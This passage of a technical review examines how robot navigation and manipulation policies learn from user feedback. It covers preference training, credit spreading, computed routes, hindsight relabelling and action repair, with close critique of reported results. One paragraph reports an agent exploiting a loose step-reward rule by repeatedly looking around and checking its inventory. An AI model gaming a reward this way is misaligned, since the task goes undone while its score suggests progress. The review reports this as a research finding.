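The robot keeps moving while the Monitor runs. When the controller accepts a "lost" verdict, it halts the robot, and a remote operator either marks a destination in the camera image or tells the robot which way to turn. Recovery starts from where the robot stopped, because it doesn't retrace its steps.

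For later training, the system goes back from the "lost" verdict to the nearest earlier point that the Monitor had passed. It pairs the policy's original decision there, y⁻, with a better one based on the operator's correction, y⁺. In the example house, this could be the choice in the corridor, with the living room preferred to the kitchen. The training method is *direct preference optimisation*, which makes a model favour one of two outputs more strongly than a frozen copy of it does. Its loss here is

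L = −log σ(β · Δ) − λ · s(y⁺),

where s is the average log-probability of the words that express the corrected decision, and Δ is how much further s(y⁺) exceeds s(y⁻) in the trained model than in the frozen copy. The second term keeps the preferred decision probable in its own right. The loss ignores the rest of the episode, so entering the corridor incurs no penalty. But the operator gives the correction where the robot stopped, perhaps several moves after the decision that the system wants to change, and the training is only as good as the translation from one place to the other.

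With human help during the test, the full system succeeds in 76.2% of episodes on R2R-CE and 66.3% on RxR-CE, a similar benchmark with instructions in several languages. Most of the improvement comes from the help. DualVLN, the underlying navigator, reaches 64.3% and 61.4% alone, and 75.5% and 65.6% with help but no extra training. The extra training therefore adds 0.7 percentage points on each benchmark.

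Preference training makes more difference when nobody is helping the agent. On RxR-CE, the part of DualVLN that chooses where to go succeeds in 52.88% of episodes by itself. Preference training raises this to 55.03%, while additional imitation learning raises it only to 53.41%.

The Monitor is not very accurate. Liu and colleagues tested it on 2,190 states, half of them lost. It caught 63% of the lost states, but only 56% of its alarms were correct, so it also raised an alarm in about half of the states that were on track. At those rates, if one state in ten were lost, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. Some of the gain from human help may therefore come from an operator steering a robot that wasn't lost. The help can also make routes much longer. The success rate of InternVLA-N1, another navigator, rose from 55.4% to 69.9% on R2R-CE, while its SPL fell from 52.1 to 28.7.

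### When spreading credit evenly works better

FETA and AVERT-VLN both concentrate training on one decision. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that concentrating credit was harmful in software agents. The main test simulates customer service for a shop, where an agent looks up customers and orders and then changes a database. A program checks only the final state of the database.

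Zhou and colleagues collected one batch of attempts per run and trained several copies of the agent on it. Three of the copies received the same credit for each attempt, based on how many of the required database changes were right, but distributed it differently:

| How the credit was distributed | Required changes made correctly after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.2% |
| Evenly over all turns | 56.3% |
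| On turns that visibly changed the database correctly | 51.0% |
| On random turns | 51.3% |

Choosing the turns that made visible progress was no better than choosing turns at random. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the chosen turns covering too few of the necessary steps. In 98% of attempts, all the visible progress came from one turn, the final change to the database, but a successful attempt took five to eight steps. The agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product before it can exchange anything. Those lookups got no credit because they leave the database unchanged.

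In a second experiment, with a different model and benchmark, they kept the total credit fixed and varied how many steps shared it. Putting all the credit on a single turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over every turn. Sharing it among about three steps reduced the loss to 1.7 points, and sharing it among all the tool calls eliminated the loss. Ge (2026), in *Coverage, Not Credit*, reports a similar pattern in choosing which components of an agent to adjust. On the tasks used for tuning, directing effort according to past failures never did significantly better than dividing it evenly.

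These results are compatible with FETA's because Zhou and colleagues only redistributed existing credit. Assigning the final result to one turn adds no evidence about that turn, whereas FETA's user gives a new answer about the action in question. Zhou and colleagues also measured a single round of training on one batch, while FETA makes thousands of small updates at different steps, so its questions can eventually cover many kinds of decision. The tasks differ too, since every move in a building can be scored using a map, but a lookup can't be scored by checking the database.

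FETA's results also show a benefit from coverage. When Wang and colleagues allowed more questions per route, the success rate rose further, but each extra question added less. They chose one question per route to limit the burden on the user.

In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language agent on household tasks in a text simulation and had another model judge whether each step made progress. The agent's success rate rose to 90.0%, compared with 66.3% when every step received the same credit from the outcome. But the judgements had to be good. When a simple rule approved any valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, the agent learned to look around and check what it was carrying. Its success rate in a shorter test was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for outcome credit alone.

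*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the effect of choosing which steps to train on from the effect of having information about those steps. It trains agents that answer questions by searching the web, and estimates the value of an action by trying several alternatives from the same point and comparing the results. Training only on actions at uncertain points gave an average score of 58.4, against 57.5 for training on all actions. When the agents still trained only on uncertain points, but with the outcome of the whole attempt in place of the estimates, the score fell to 52.9. Ordinary training, which gives every action in an attempt equal credit, scored 57.0.

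Shen and colleagues can succeed with uncertain points, which FETA avoids, because they use a policy-gradient loss. That loss is still effective when the options are equally likely, whereas the gradient of FETA's entropy loss is zero there.

Wang and colleagues' ablation does not test a version of FETA that applies the user's verdict on the whole episode only to the step FETA selects, which would be the equivalent of the version that scored 52.9. This test would show how much of FETA's gain comes from the choice of step and how much from the extra information in the user's answer. The software-agent results suggest that FETA would do worse than ATENA without that information.

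## Turning a corrected destination into a route: user-feedback-driven adaptation

FETA and AVERT-VLN get information about one action at a time. Yu and colleagues instead ask the user only for the destination. A search algorithm uses the agent's own map to find a route there, and the policy learns to imitate the complete route (*path-level supervision*).

### From the answer to the route

The system extends GR-DUET, which Hong and colleagues developed from DUET for their GSA-R2R benchmark. Both DUET and GR-DUET keep a *topological map*, a graph whose nodes are places the agent has seen and whose edges are the paths between them. DUET starts a new map for every episode, whereas GR-DUET keeps one map per building and extends it in each episode. At every position, GR-DUET stores the camera images and coordinates and adds the neighbouring positions it could move to.

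For an episode that ended at position v and had the goal g, the simulated user returns

F(v, g) = g if v ≠ g (a goal correction), or v if v = g (a success confirmation).

Both cases give the same result, because v is g in the second. The system therefore has the correct destination after every episode, and from then on it processes successes and failures the same way.

This user confirms only the exact camera position, so an agent that stops two metres away gets a correction even though it is within the benchmark's 3-metre limit.

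A* search, a standard shortest-path algorithm for graphs, then finds the route. It repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest sum of length so far and estimated distance remaining. If the estimate, often the straight-line distance, never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* returns a shortest route.

The instruction I and the computed route τ⁺ become one training example. Over the whole set D of such examples, the policy minimises the usual imitation loss,

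L(θ) = −Σ₍I, τ⁺₎ Σₜ log π(aₜ⁺ | I, vₜ, oₜ, M),

where aₜ⁺ is the next move along the route (or stopping, at its end), vₜ is the agent's position, oₜ is what it sees there and M is the stored map. Yu and colleagues mix these examples with the data on which GR-DUET originally learned, so that the agent keeps its general skills while it adapts.

Imitating a computed route can reinforce the correct moves in a failed episode. In the example house, any computed route out of the hall enters the corridor, so the imitation loss makes that move slightly more probable. Given only "failed" for the same episode, FeedTTA would make that move slightly less probable.

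### Two routes to the study

The turn into the kitchen is harder to correct. When the user answers "study" after the failed trip, the agent's map has all five rooms but only four of the five connections. The agent saw the living room from the corridor and the study from the kitchen, but it never entered either room, so its map lacks the door between them.

The only route on this map runs from the hall through the corridor and the kitchen to the study, so the policy will learn to make a wrong turn into the kitchen when told to "go past the sofa". Imitating the computed route pushes the kitchen's logit up with a gradient of 0.45. If the user had only said "failed", which is less informative than a corrected destination, REINFORCE would have pushed the logit down with a gradient of the same size.

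It also learns to walk on from the kitchen into the study. On its next attempt, it would probably reach the lamp, which would count as a success on the benchmark.

Once the agent has been through the living room on another errand, its map holds both routes. The map treats them as equally long, so the choice depends on some detail of the program, such as the order in which it stores the rooms. Measuring in metres would break the tie, but not in favour of the route the instruction describes. If the kitchen route is 9.0 metres and the living room route is 9.4, A* returns the kitchen route every time, because it compares lengths and doesn't use the instruction's words about the sofa.

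The same thing can happen after a success. Suppose the agent follows the instruction to walk past the sofa to the lamp, and the user confirms that it arrived. The system then computes a new route to the confirmed position and trains on that instead of the route the agent walked. The new route may go through the kitchen. Recomputing is useful when the agent has wandered, because the policy then learns a direct route instead of its own detour. But it can also replace a route that followed the instruction with one that doesn't. Keeping the agent's own route whenever it is no longer than the computed one would avoid this without any more work from the user.

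GSA-R2R is poorly suited to revealing such mistakes. After 500 instructions per building, 88.15% of the computed routes match the reference routes that the instructions describe. A shortest-path search could match that many only if nearly all the reference routes were shortest paths, so the benchmark's simulated users rarely want a longer route. A real user might want one to avoid a wet floor or a sleeping baby, and the system would then train the robot on the shorter one.

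### What an incomplete map leaves out

Yu and colleagues measured how the computed routes improve as the agent explores. After 100 instructions, the agent had visited 76.61% of the positions in a building, and 39.83% of the computed routes matched the reference. After 500 instructions, it had visited 94.08% of the positions, and 88.15% of the routes matched.

Matching routes are so much rarer than visited positions at first because one missing position can keep a route from matching. A typical route has six positions, and the system already has the first and the last. If each of the other four independently has a 0.766 probability of being on the map, all four are there only 34% of the time. At a probability of 0.941, the figure is 78%. The measured rates are a little higher, probably because many routes run through the same few corridors, which the agent visits early.

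These figures also imply that the system computes its routes after the exploration, not at the end of each episode. About 40 of the first 100 routes matched, and about 441 of all 500 did. If the first 100 had stayed as they were, 401 of the remaining 400 would have had to match, which is impossible. So the system wouldn't use the correction about the study until the agent had run many other errands, and by then the agent would probably have found the door from the living room. Waiting makes the routes better, but the user sees no improvement in the meantime.

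#### Two filters

The system keeps only computed routes with five to seven positions, or four to six links, which is the range in the original R2R benchmark. The filter works well because it uses knowledge of how the benchmark's makers chose their routes. The agent carried out about 12,000 instructions in 24 buildings. Before filtering, 88.15% of the computed routes matched the reference exactly, or about 10,580. About 11,300 routes passed the filter, and 10,587 of those matched, so the filter removed hardly any matching routes and about half of the mismatched ones.

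The filter would work less well in a home, because it would throw away the user's answers about both short and long errands. Many errands go to the next room, which may be one or two links away, and some go from the attic to the garden.

Yu and colleagues also tried training only on routes that exactly matched the reference routes. A deployed robot could not do this because it has no reference routes, but the test might show whether the wrong routes do any harm. The success rate was 76.33% both with and without this second filter.

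That is limited evidence, because the filter removed only about 7% of the training routes. Even if those routes were quite harmful, keeping them might have lowered the score by less than the variation between two training runs. The success rate also measures only whether the agent reaches the right place, not how it gets there, and all the removed routes led to the right place.

Some instructions in GSA-R2R are also inaccurate, so a route can match the reference exactly and still contradict the instruction that the policy learns to associate with it. The filter doesn't remove these cases. The test also doesn't cover a newly delivered robot, most of whose computed routes would be wrong.

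### DAgger and what its expert knows

A policy trained only to imitate correct routes gets no practice at recovering from a wrong turn. It learns what to do in the corridor and the living room, but if it strays into a bathroom, none of its training examples cover the situation.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, deals with this by letting the policy make its own mistakes during training. *DAgger for Embodied Policies*, RLinf's guide to one software implementation, explains that the policy acts, an expert labels the states it visits with the right action, and the algorithm adds these labels to the training data. The policy then learns how to get back on route after entering the bathroom by mistake, as well as how to go past it.

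In Yu and colleagues' version, the agent acts partly on its current policy and partly at random, and the expert is a program that gives the best action at each position. The program can rate actions either by the remaining distance to the goal or by nDTW, which requires a reference route. In the corridor of the example house, an expert that uses distance rates the kitchen and the living room equally. An expert that uses nDTW gives a higher rating to whichever room is on its reference route, so its ratings are only as good as that route.

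Yu and colleagues do not specify whether the expert measures distances on the agent's map or on a complete map of the building, and the two can give different routes. For example, the map from the failed trip lacks the door between the living room and the study. If the agent wanders into the living room during training, an expert using that map sends it back through the corridor and the kitchen, while an expert using the complete map sends it straight through the door. With the complete map, part of the improvement would come from information that neither the user nor the robot has.

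The training could realistically use the complete map, because it has to take place in some sort of simulation. One stage runs for 30,000 episodes, which at a minute per episode would take a physical robot about three weeks of continuous driving. A deployed robot could instead practise on its own stored map and images, but only in places it had already been.

### Results on GSA-R2R

The main test uses plainly worded instructions in residential buildings. GR-DUET succeeds in 66.96% of episodes without feedback and 76.33% after training on the computed routes. Its SPL rises from 61.22 to 70.99.

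The agent improved mostly by getting near the goal more often. It came within range at some point in 83.21% of episodes, up from 76.58%, which accounts for 6.6 of the 9.4 points it gained. The rest came from stopping there more reliably. Its routes also became slightly shorter, averaging 9.03 metres instead of 9.80, as one would expect from a policy that imitates shortest paths.

Fewer answers also help. The table gives the number of instructions that the agent carried out and the number of answers that went into the training:

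| Instructions carried out | Answers used | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GR-DUET) | None | 66.96 | 61.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 72.29 | 66.20 |
| 300 | 100 | 73.38 | 68.19 |
| 300 | 300 | 74.00 | 69.45 |
| 500 | 100 | 73.83 | 67.59 |
| 500 | 300 | 74.58 | 69.27 |
| 500 | 500 | 76.33 | 70.99 |

More than half of the gain comes with the first 100 answers. Three rows of the table use 100 answers each and differ only in how much the agent had explored. Between 100 and 500 instructions, the share of correct routes rises from about 40% to about 88%, but the success rate rises by only 1.5 points. This is better evidence than the filter test that a wrong route to the right place does little harm, at least to a measure that ignores the route. However, chance could account for much of the 1.5-point difference.

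#### Answers per building

The numbers in the table appear to be per building. Yu and colleagues describe their training set as 500 samples, but 12,000 routes across 24 buildings is 500 per building. "100 answers" would therefore mean 2,400 in total. A household that sent its robot on five errands a day would need 20 days to give 100 answers and more than three months to give 500.

The paper does not say whether the test instructions were among those that had received feedback, but the scores suggest they weren't. Using 500 of each building's 600 instructions for training would leave 100 for testing, or 2,400 across all buildings. Every success rate in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 2,400: 76.33% is 1,832 and 66.96% is 1,607. This pattern would be very unlikely if the test had used all 14,400 instructions.

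New instructions can still send the robot to destinations it has already practised reaching. Suppose a building has 117 positions, the average in R2R, and each instruction picks its goal at random. After 100 answers, the user will have named a little over half of the positions as a goal at least once. After 500, the user will have named all but 1% or 2%. By the time of the test, the policy has practised going to almost every place it could be sent. This is fine for a household robot, but the result is weak evidence of how well the robot would do in a house it had not yet learned.

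#### The stored map

Starting the test with the map built during the earlier exploration raises the success rate from 76.33% to 79.04% and SPL from 70.99 to 74.40. Without it, the adapted policy starts with an empty map and has to rebuild it during the test, which takes many episodes. In one of the largest GSA-R2R buildings, Hong and colleagues found that GR-DUET's map covered 4% of the positions after one episode, 68% after 100 and 98.5% after 600. Storing the map takes little space, since the maps and cached image features for all 24 buildings total less than 19 megabytes.

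GR-DUET can use a stored map without any feedback, so the best comparison for the 79.04% would be GR-DUET with the same map loaded. Yu and colleagues report only the 66.96% it reached without that map. The 12-point lead therefore combines the effect of the user's answers with the effect of having explored the building beforehand.

### Comparison with other ways of adapting

Hong et al. and Wang et al. tested other methods in the same 24 buildings. Each row of the table gives a method's score before and after adaptation. The row for the map kept between episodes compares DUET with GR-DUET.

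| Method | What the user supplies | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent on DUET (Hong and colleagues) | Nothing | 57.7 → 57.2 | 47.0 → 44.2 |
| Back-translation on DUET (Hong and colleagues) | Nothing | 57.7 → 61.3 | 47.0 → 57.7 |
| Map kept between episodes (Hong and colleagues) | Nothing | 57.7 → 69.3 | 47.0 → 64.3 |
| FeedTTA on GR-DUET (Wang and colleagues) | Yes or no about the episode | 69 → 69 | 64 → 64 |
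| ATENA on GR-DUET (Wang and colleagues) | Yes or no about the episode | 69 → 67 | 64 → 64 |
| FETA on GR-DUET (Wang and colleagues) | Yes or no about one action | 69 → 71 | 64 → 67 |
| Computed routes on GR-DUET (Yu and colleagues) | The destination | 66.96 → 76.33 | 61.22 → 70.99 |

Naming the destination looks far better than answering yes or no. It gains more than nine points, while the best yes-or-no method gains two. A destination carries more information, and it gives the policy a goal to pursue rather than just behavior to avoid.

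But the training was also very different. FeedTTA, ATENA and FETA update the policy after an episode and then move on to the next, and every episode counts towards the score, including the early ones in which the policy has barely changed. Yu and colleagues collect all their answers first, train for about 60,000 optimisation steps and only then start scoring. FETA receives answers for about 70% of episodes and makes one small update for each, or about 10,000 updates over the 14,400 instructions. Nobody has evaluated a yes-or-no method with the same number of training steps and the same separate test, so how much of the difference comes from the answers is unknown.

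GR-DUET's starting score also differs between the tests, at 69% in one and 67% in the other. A shorter test leaves it less time to build its map, which probably explains some of the gap. But DUET, which keeps no map between episodes, also scores lower in Yu and colleagues' test, at 54.04% instead of 57.7%, so their test episodes may be harder.

#### Practice without a user

Back-translation makes it even harder to attribute the whole gain to the user's answers. It works in the opposite direction from a correction. A program picks a route through places the agent has already visited, a language model trained on navigation instructions writes an instruction for it, and the policy learns to imitate the route. This produces the same kind of training example as a correction, a shortest path on the agent's own map paired with an instruction, without any input from the user.

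It raised DUET's success rate by 3.6 points and its SPL by nearly 11. Just practising short routes in the right building evidently helps. Hong and colleagues point out that the shortest path on a partial map may not be the shortest path in the building, a weakness that also affects routes computed after a correction.

Yu and colleagues compare their adapted agent with the original GR-DUET, but not with a GR-DUET that had the same amount of extra practice on routes with machine-written instructions. The second comparison would isolate what the user contributes by pairing their own words with the place they meant.

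Results for other styles of speech suggest that this pairing matters. When Hong and colleagues reworded the instructions to sound like the staff or customers of a shop or cinema, back-translation raised DUET's success rate only from 39.6% to 41.2%. The language model used for back-translation wrote in the plain style, so the policy was never trained on the style it was tested on. A user's answer always comes with a sentence in the user's own style. Yu and colleagues tested only residential buildings, so it is still unknown how well corrections work in shops and cinemas.

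### Several people in one house

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of learning from more than one person, using the GSA-R2R instructions in the voices of four television characters and a child.

In *continual adaptation*, the policy learns from one set of answers after another. It starts with the plain instructions and goes on to two of the five speakers, with 500 answers per building at each stage. Over five runs with different speakers, its final success rate averaged 73.25%, compared with 71.94% for training on a single speaker's answers. The extra 1.3 points took three times as many answers and three times the computing. In one of the five runs, the final policy did slightly worse than a policy that had learned from only one of its two speakers.

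The two speakers' answers may also have given the robot less new information than their number suggests. GSA-R2R has five instructions for each route, one in each voice, so the second speaker may have corrected the robot on routes it had already practised with the first.

In *hybrid adaptation*, each of the five speakers contributes 100 answers, and the policy trains once on the mixture. It reached 71.43%, only half a point below the average for a single speaker with 500 answers. A family could probably share one robot without training it separately for each person.

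Yu and colleagues report that hybrid adaptation gains 4.47 points over GR-DUET's 66.96%, but that baseline comes from the plain instructions in the other 24 buildings. The reworded instructions belong to 21 different houses. Hong and colleagues report that GR-DUET scores between 60.9% and 67.1% with these speakers, averaging 64.8%, so the true gain may well be larger than 4.47 points.

### The time between an answer and an improvement

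One stage of training takes about 82 hours on a single high-end graphics card, so a continual run with three stages takes 246 hours. FETA needs far less computing. On REVERIE, Wang and colleagues measured 157 milliseconds of computing per episode for DUET without adaptation and 244 with FETA. A robot with FETA can use the answer to one errand on the next, whereas one that learns from computed routes needs weeks of errands to complete its map and then more than three days to train.

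The delay would be easier to accept for a company that runs many robots. The 82 hours covered all 24 buildings together, or about three and a half hours each. The company could train overnight on a central computer and send the new policy to the robots, along with their maps. A single household would have to run a graphics card for several days, and repeat the training if it moved.

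## Reusing failed attempts: relabelling and repair

Yu and colleagues can compute a route because the user names the destination and the agent has a map. Often a robot has neither a named destination nor a map, only a record of its actions and feedback that it failed. Two methods can still turn that record into an example for imitation. *Relabelling* changes the goal to one that the recorded actions achieved, and *repair* replaces the actions that went wrong while keeping the original goal.

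### Hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain relabelling with a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot. Their algorithm, HER, needs a function m that gives, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. It works as follows:

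1. The agent pursues a goal g, and the algorithm records the states s₀…s_T and the actions.
2. The algorithm stores every step with the goal g and its reward, which is 0 if the step reaches the goal and −1 if it doesn't.
3. It stores every step again with the goal g′ = m(s_T), which the final state satisfies, and recomputes the rewards for g′.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains on random samples from both sets of steps.

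The third step is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. For example, the corridor leads to the kitchen whichever room the agent is looking for.

In the example house, the failed trip to the study ended in the kitchen. Two of its three decisions were wrong under the user's instruction, but none is wrong once the trip is relabelled as one to the kitchen. Like a computed route, the relabelled example makes the agent more likely to enter the corridor. It doesn't show the agent where the study is, so it helps with reaching the study only if the policy applies what the two trips have in common, such as the way out of the hall.

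Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a puzzle in which the agent must turn a row of n bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ patterns, so an agent that starts by guessing will almost never see a success. An ordinary algorithm solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with HER.

### When relabelling misleads

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that HER is unbiased if actions have fixed results and the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. They also proved that HER can be biased when actions have random results. Their counterexample adds one action that moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, HER records the jump as a good way of getting to that place, so the agent learns to jump every time.

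A locked door can have a similar effect. Suppose the door between the kitchen and the study is locked three times out of four, and the agent gives up in the kitchen when the door is locked. Relabelling turns these failed trips to the study into successful trips to the kitchen. If the algorithm trained only on relabelled goals, every example of going through the kitchen to the study would be a success.

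HER also keeps the original goals, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In a common setting, it uses the original goal for one sample in five and a relabelled goal for the rest. If the new goal is always the final position, the successful trip counts as one full trip to the study, and the three failures together count as 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of a trip. The kitchen route then appears to work 1/1.6 = 62.5% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

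*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias and describes the resulting behaviour as a tendency to "run red lights". In its example, a short path crosses a square that has a 75% chance of stopping the robot. A robot trained with HER prefers this path, while one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning takes the longer, safe route and succeeds more often.

USHER gives less weight to outcomes that relabelling over-represents. Finding the door open makes the label "study" four times as likely as it was before the agent tried the door, so that outcome should get a quarter of the weight. The examples for the study also have to include the locked door, so USHER mixes in goals drawn at random. The correction depends on a learned estimate of where the agent tends to end up, and a newly delivered robot would have little data to learn it from.

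Relabelling can also fill the training data with goals that users are unlikely to set. For example, if an agent keeps stopping in the corridor, relabelling turns those failures into many correct examples of going to the corridor.

### ILIAD: a teacher describes what the agent did

HER relabels a failed attempt with a new goal position, but an agent that follows language needs the new goal in words. In *ACTRCE* (2019), an early system, a teacher supplied these goals. In one variant, the teacher did so only during the first 10% or 1% of training.

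Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, built a complete training method, ILIAD, on such sentences. The agent receives a request and carries it out as well as it can. The teacher then describes the route it took, without saying whether it was right. The agent trains on the pair as if the description had been the request, by maximising

Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, d),

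where d is the description and the aₜ are the actions it actually took. After the failed trip to the study, the teacher might say "go down the corridor, turn into the kitchen and stop". The agent can learn from this what "corridor" and "kitchen" mean, and use both words in later requests.

An untrained agent wanders, so descriptions of its routes don't resemble requests. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm, ADEL, therefore takes some of its routes from a second policy that produces plausible routes without reading the instruction. ADEL relies on this policy less as training goes on, but without it the agent never succeeded.

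They compared ADEL with DAgger and REINFORCE. All the agents began untrained and learned to follow R2R instructions:

| What the teacher gives | Algorithm | Success on the test set | Episodes with feedback to reach 30% on the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right action at every position | DAgger | 32.0% | 45,000 |
| A description of the route | ADEL | 31.9% | 406,000 |
| Yes or no | REINFORCE | 20.5% | Never reached |
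| A score for distance to the goal | REINFORCE | 11.3% | Never reached |

The agent trained on descriptions did almost as well as the one trained on demonstrations, but it needed nine times as many examples. The agents trained on rewards remained below 30% after more than a million answers. All of these agents were learning a language from scratch. At five errands a day, a household would take over 200 years to provide 406,000 descriptions, so ILIAD would be practical only for a robot that already understood most instructions.

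Nguyen and colleagues point out that teachers can give rewards or descriptions without learning to control the robot. But giving a description is much more work than saying yes or no. As with FETA's questions, the teacher has to have watched the robot or look at its recording. For a description, they have to follow the whole route and then describe it in a sentence or two.

A short description also leaves out what distinguishes one route from another. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a version of ADEL converges for tasks with a single decision if the descriptions are rich enough to tell different actions apart. A teacher who described both routes in the example house as "go to the study" would not meet this condition, and the agent could not learn how the sofa relates to the choice of route.

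The experiments used a program in place of people. A language model trained on R2R wrote the descriptions, and a second model tried to follow them so that the program could discard any that led somewhere else. When the agent's route was close enough to the right one, the program returned one of the original human instructions.

### Pretrained models as teachers

A vision-language model can write the description from the robot's camera images, so the user doesn't have to. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) does this for navigation with a system called Φ-Nav. A 7-billion-parameter model takes the images from a trip, along with one human-written instruction as a style example, and writes an instruction for the route the agent took. The policy then learns to imitate that route when given the new instruction.

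The model sometimes describes things that weren't there, so Φ-Nav weights each example by how well the sentence and the landmarks it mentions match the images. The machine-written instructions score 0.32 on average, against 0.52 for human ones. With this weighting, Φ-Nav raised ETPNav's success rate on R2R-CE in unfamiliar buildings from 57.2% to 62.6%. When every example had full weight, the rate rose only to 58.6%. On RxR-CE, where instructions average about 120 words and are harder to write, Φ-Nav added only one point.

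Φ-Nav has so far been trained in simulated buildings rather than in deployment, with a program also supplying the right action at every step. A household robot could write instructions for its own trips, but nobody has tested whether that would help without the program's corrections.

The best result for relabelling on a physical robot comes from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, LfH, builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes several attempts at one instruction and compares them. Attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, has the advantage

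Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every Rᵢ equals μ and the group teaches the policy nothing.

LfH picks one failed attempt and shows its video to a vision-language model, along with a list of the objects in the scene. If the robot was told to put a green container in a bowl and put a roll of tape there instead, the model writes the new instruction "put the tape in the bowl". It can also answer that nothing of interest happened. The model then judges every attempt in the group against the new instruction, and GRPO trains on those judgements as well as the original rewards.

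Judging the whole group also limits the damage from lucky outcomes. If the tape fell into the bowl by accident, other attempts with the same movements will count as failures. Some bias remains, because the model writes an instruction only when at least one attempt has fulfilled it.

On a real robot arm, success on the task with the green container started at 0%. After 160 attempts, it reached 56% with LfH and 22% with GRPO alone. A person judged each attempt as a success or failure in both cases, so the extra 34 points came from the vision-language model, not from more human feedback. This result comes from only one task on one robot. In simulation, over four groups of ten tasks, LfH needed about a fifth as many attempts as GRPO to reach the level at which GRPO stopped improving.

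The new instructions have to match what the robot did. On a simulated task of closing a microwave, LfH eventually reached 94% success, but this fell to 0% when Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups and changed nothing else. An earlier method that only imitates relabelled attempts reached 1.5% after 20 training steps on one group of tasks, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH. Relabelled failures seem to be useful only alongside the user's answers about the real task.

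### Repairing the actions: DGAC

Relabelling helps little when a gripper closes two centimetres to the left of a sock, because the robot has achieved nothing that anyone would ask for. It needs to learn to move two centimetres to the right. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC) to generate such corrections.

DGAC uses three models: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts what the scene will look like after a movement, and a value function that predicts how well the rest of the episode will go. Chen and colleagues first trained all three on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects. They described actions by the wrist's position and how far the hand was closed, a description that also works for a gripper. They then adapted the dynamics model and the value function on about 400 episodes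 that a robot collected by itself in three hours, and fine-tuned the policy on 25 demonstrations of each task.

A person says whether each episode succeeded and resets the scene. For a state from a failed episode, DGAC then does the following:

1. It searches the successful episodes for states with a similar predicted value and takes the one that looks most like the failed state. If even that one is too different, it attempts no repair.
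2. It generates several candidate movements, each 30 steps long, by blending what the policy would do in the failed state with what it would do in the successful one. The proportions vary at random between candidates.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each candidate, and the value function scores it.
4. The candidate with the highest score replaces the recorded movement in the training data.

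The sock may be lying somewhere else this time, so copying the successful movement outright, though simpler, may not work. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a policy trained on copied movements succeeded in 58.7% of trials, compared with 62.7% with no repairs.

#### Results on seven tasks

Chen and colleagues tested five tasks on a mobile robot, such as putting socks in a drawer and taking a drink from a microwave, and two on a fixed arm. Each task had 15 trials. The average success rate rose from 40% (42 of 105 trials) to 81% (85 of 105). The robot attempted each task 20 times in each of two rounds, so a person gave only 40 yes-or-no answers per task.

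They compared DGAC with other methods on the five tasks for the mobile robot:

| Method | How it improves the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Uses only the 25 demonstrations | 41.3% |
| SWIM | Picks movements whose predicted result is close to a goal image | 49.3% |
| LPB | Steers movements towards a goal image | 60.0% |
| AWR | Gives more weight to the better recorded movements | 60.0% |
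| RECAP, without human corrections | Labels recorded movements as better or worse | 61.3% |
| RISE, without human corrections | Adds attempts imagined by a video model | 76.0% |
| DGAC | Adds repaired movements | 85.3% |

DGAC succeeded seven more times than RISE in 75 trials, but two equally good methods would differ by that much about 18% of the time. Chen and colleagues got stronger evidence from a closer comparison, in which they rebuilt RISE's procedure with DGAC's models and the same recorded attempts. This version had a 70.7% success rate.

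They also tested the repairs directly by putting the robot back into 30 failed states, having it execute one repair and letting the original policy finish the task. The candidate that DGAC ranked highest led to success 19 times, the middle one 10 times and the lowest once. The ranking was therefore informative, although more than a third of the top-ranked repairs failed. The ranking also matters for training. With randomly chosen candidates, the policy reached only 52.0%, which is worse than with no repairs.

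#### Which failures DGAC can repair

Chen and colleagues sorted 37 failed episodes by how far things had gone wrong when the error began:

| State when the error began | Episodes | Episodes that yielded repairs | Share of moments used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly off, typically by less than 3 cm | 14 | 14 | 55% |
| Further off, but the task was still possible | 15 | 10 | 24% |
| The task was no longer possible | 8 | 3 | 18% |

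DGAC works best close to a success because it needs a similar successful state to start from. If a robot never succeeded, DGAC would have only the demonstrations to draw on, whereas LfH began with a policy that had never completed its task.

The last row shows that DGAC doesn't reliably recognise when a task has become impossible. For three of the eight episodes, it produced "repairs" even though no action could have completed the task, and the policy trained on them. These made up about 7% of all repairs. The system doesn't prompt users to report that a task has become impossible, though a user who said "failed" could probably have reported that too.

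Each repair covers only 30 steps, so DGAC also struggles with mistakes that take longer to undo. A second round of attempts helps with tasks that go wrong in more than one place. In the microwave task, the first round corrected the robot's grip. The robot then got far enough to put the object down, but put it in the wrong place, and the second round corrected that.

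## Estimating which actions helped from success labels: RECAP

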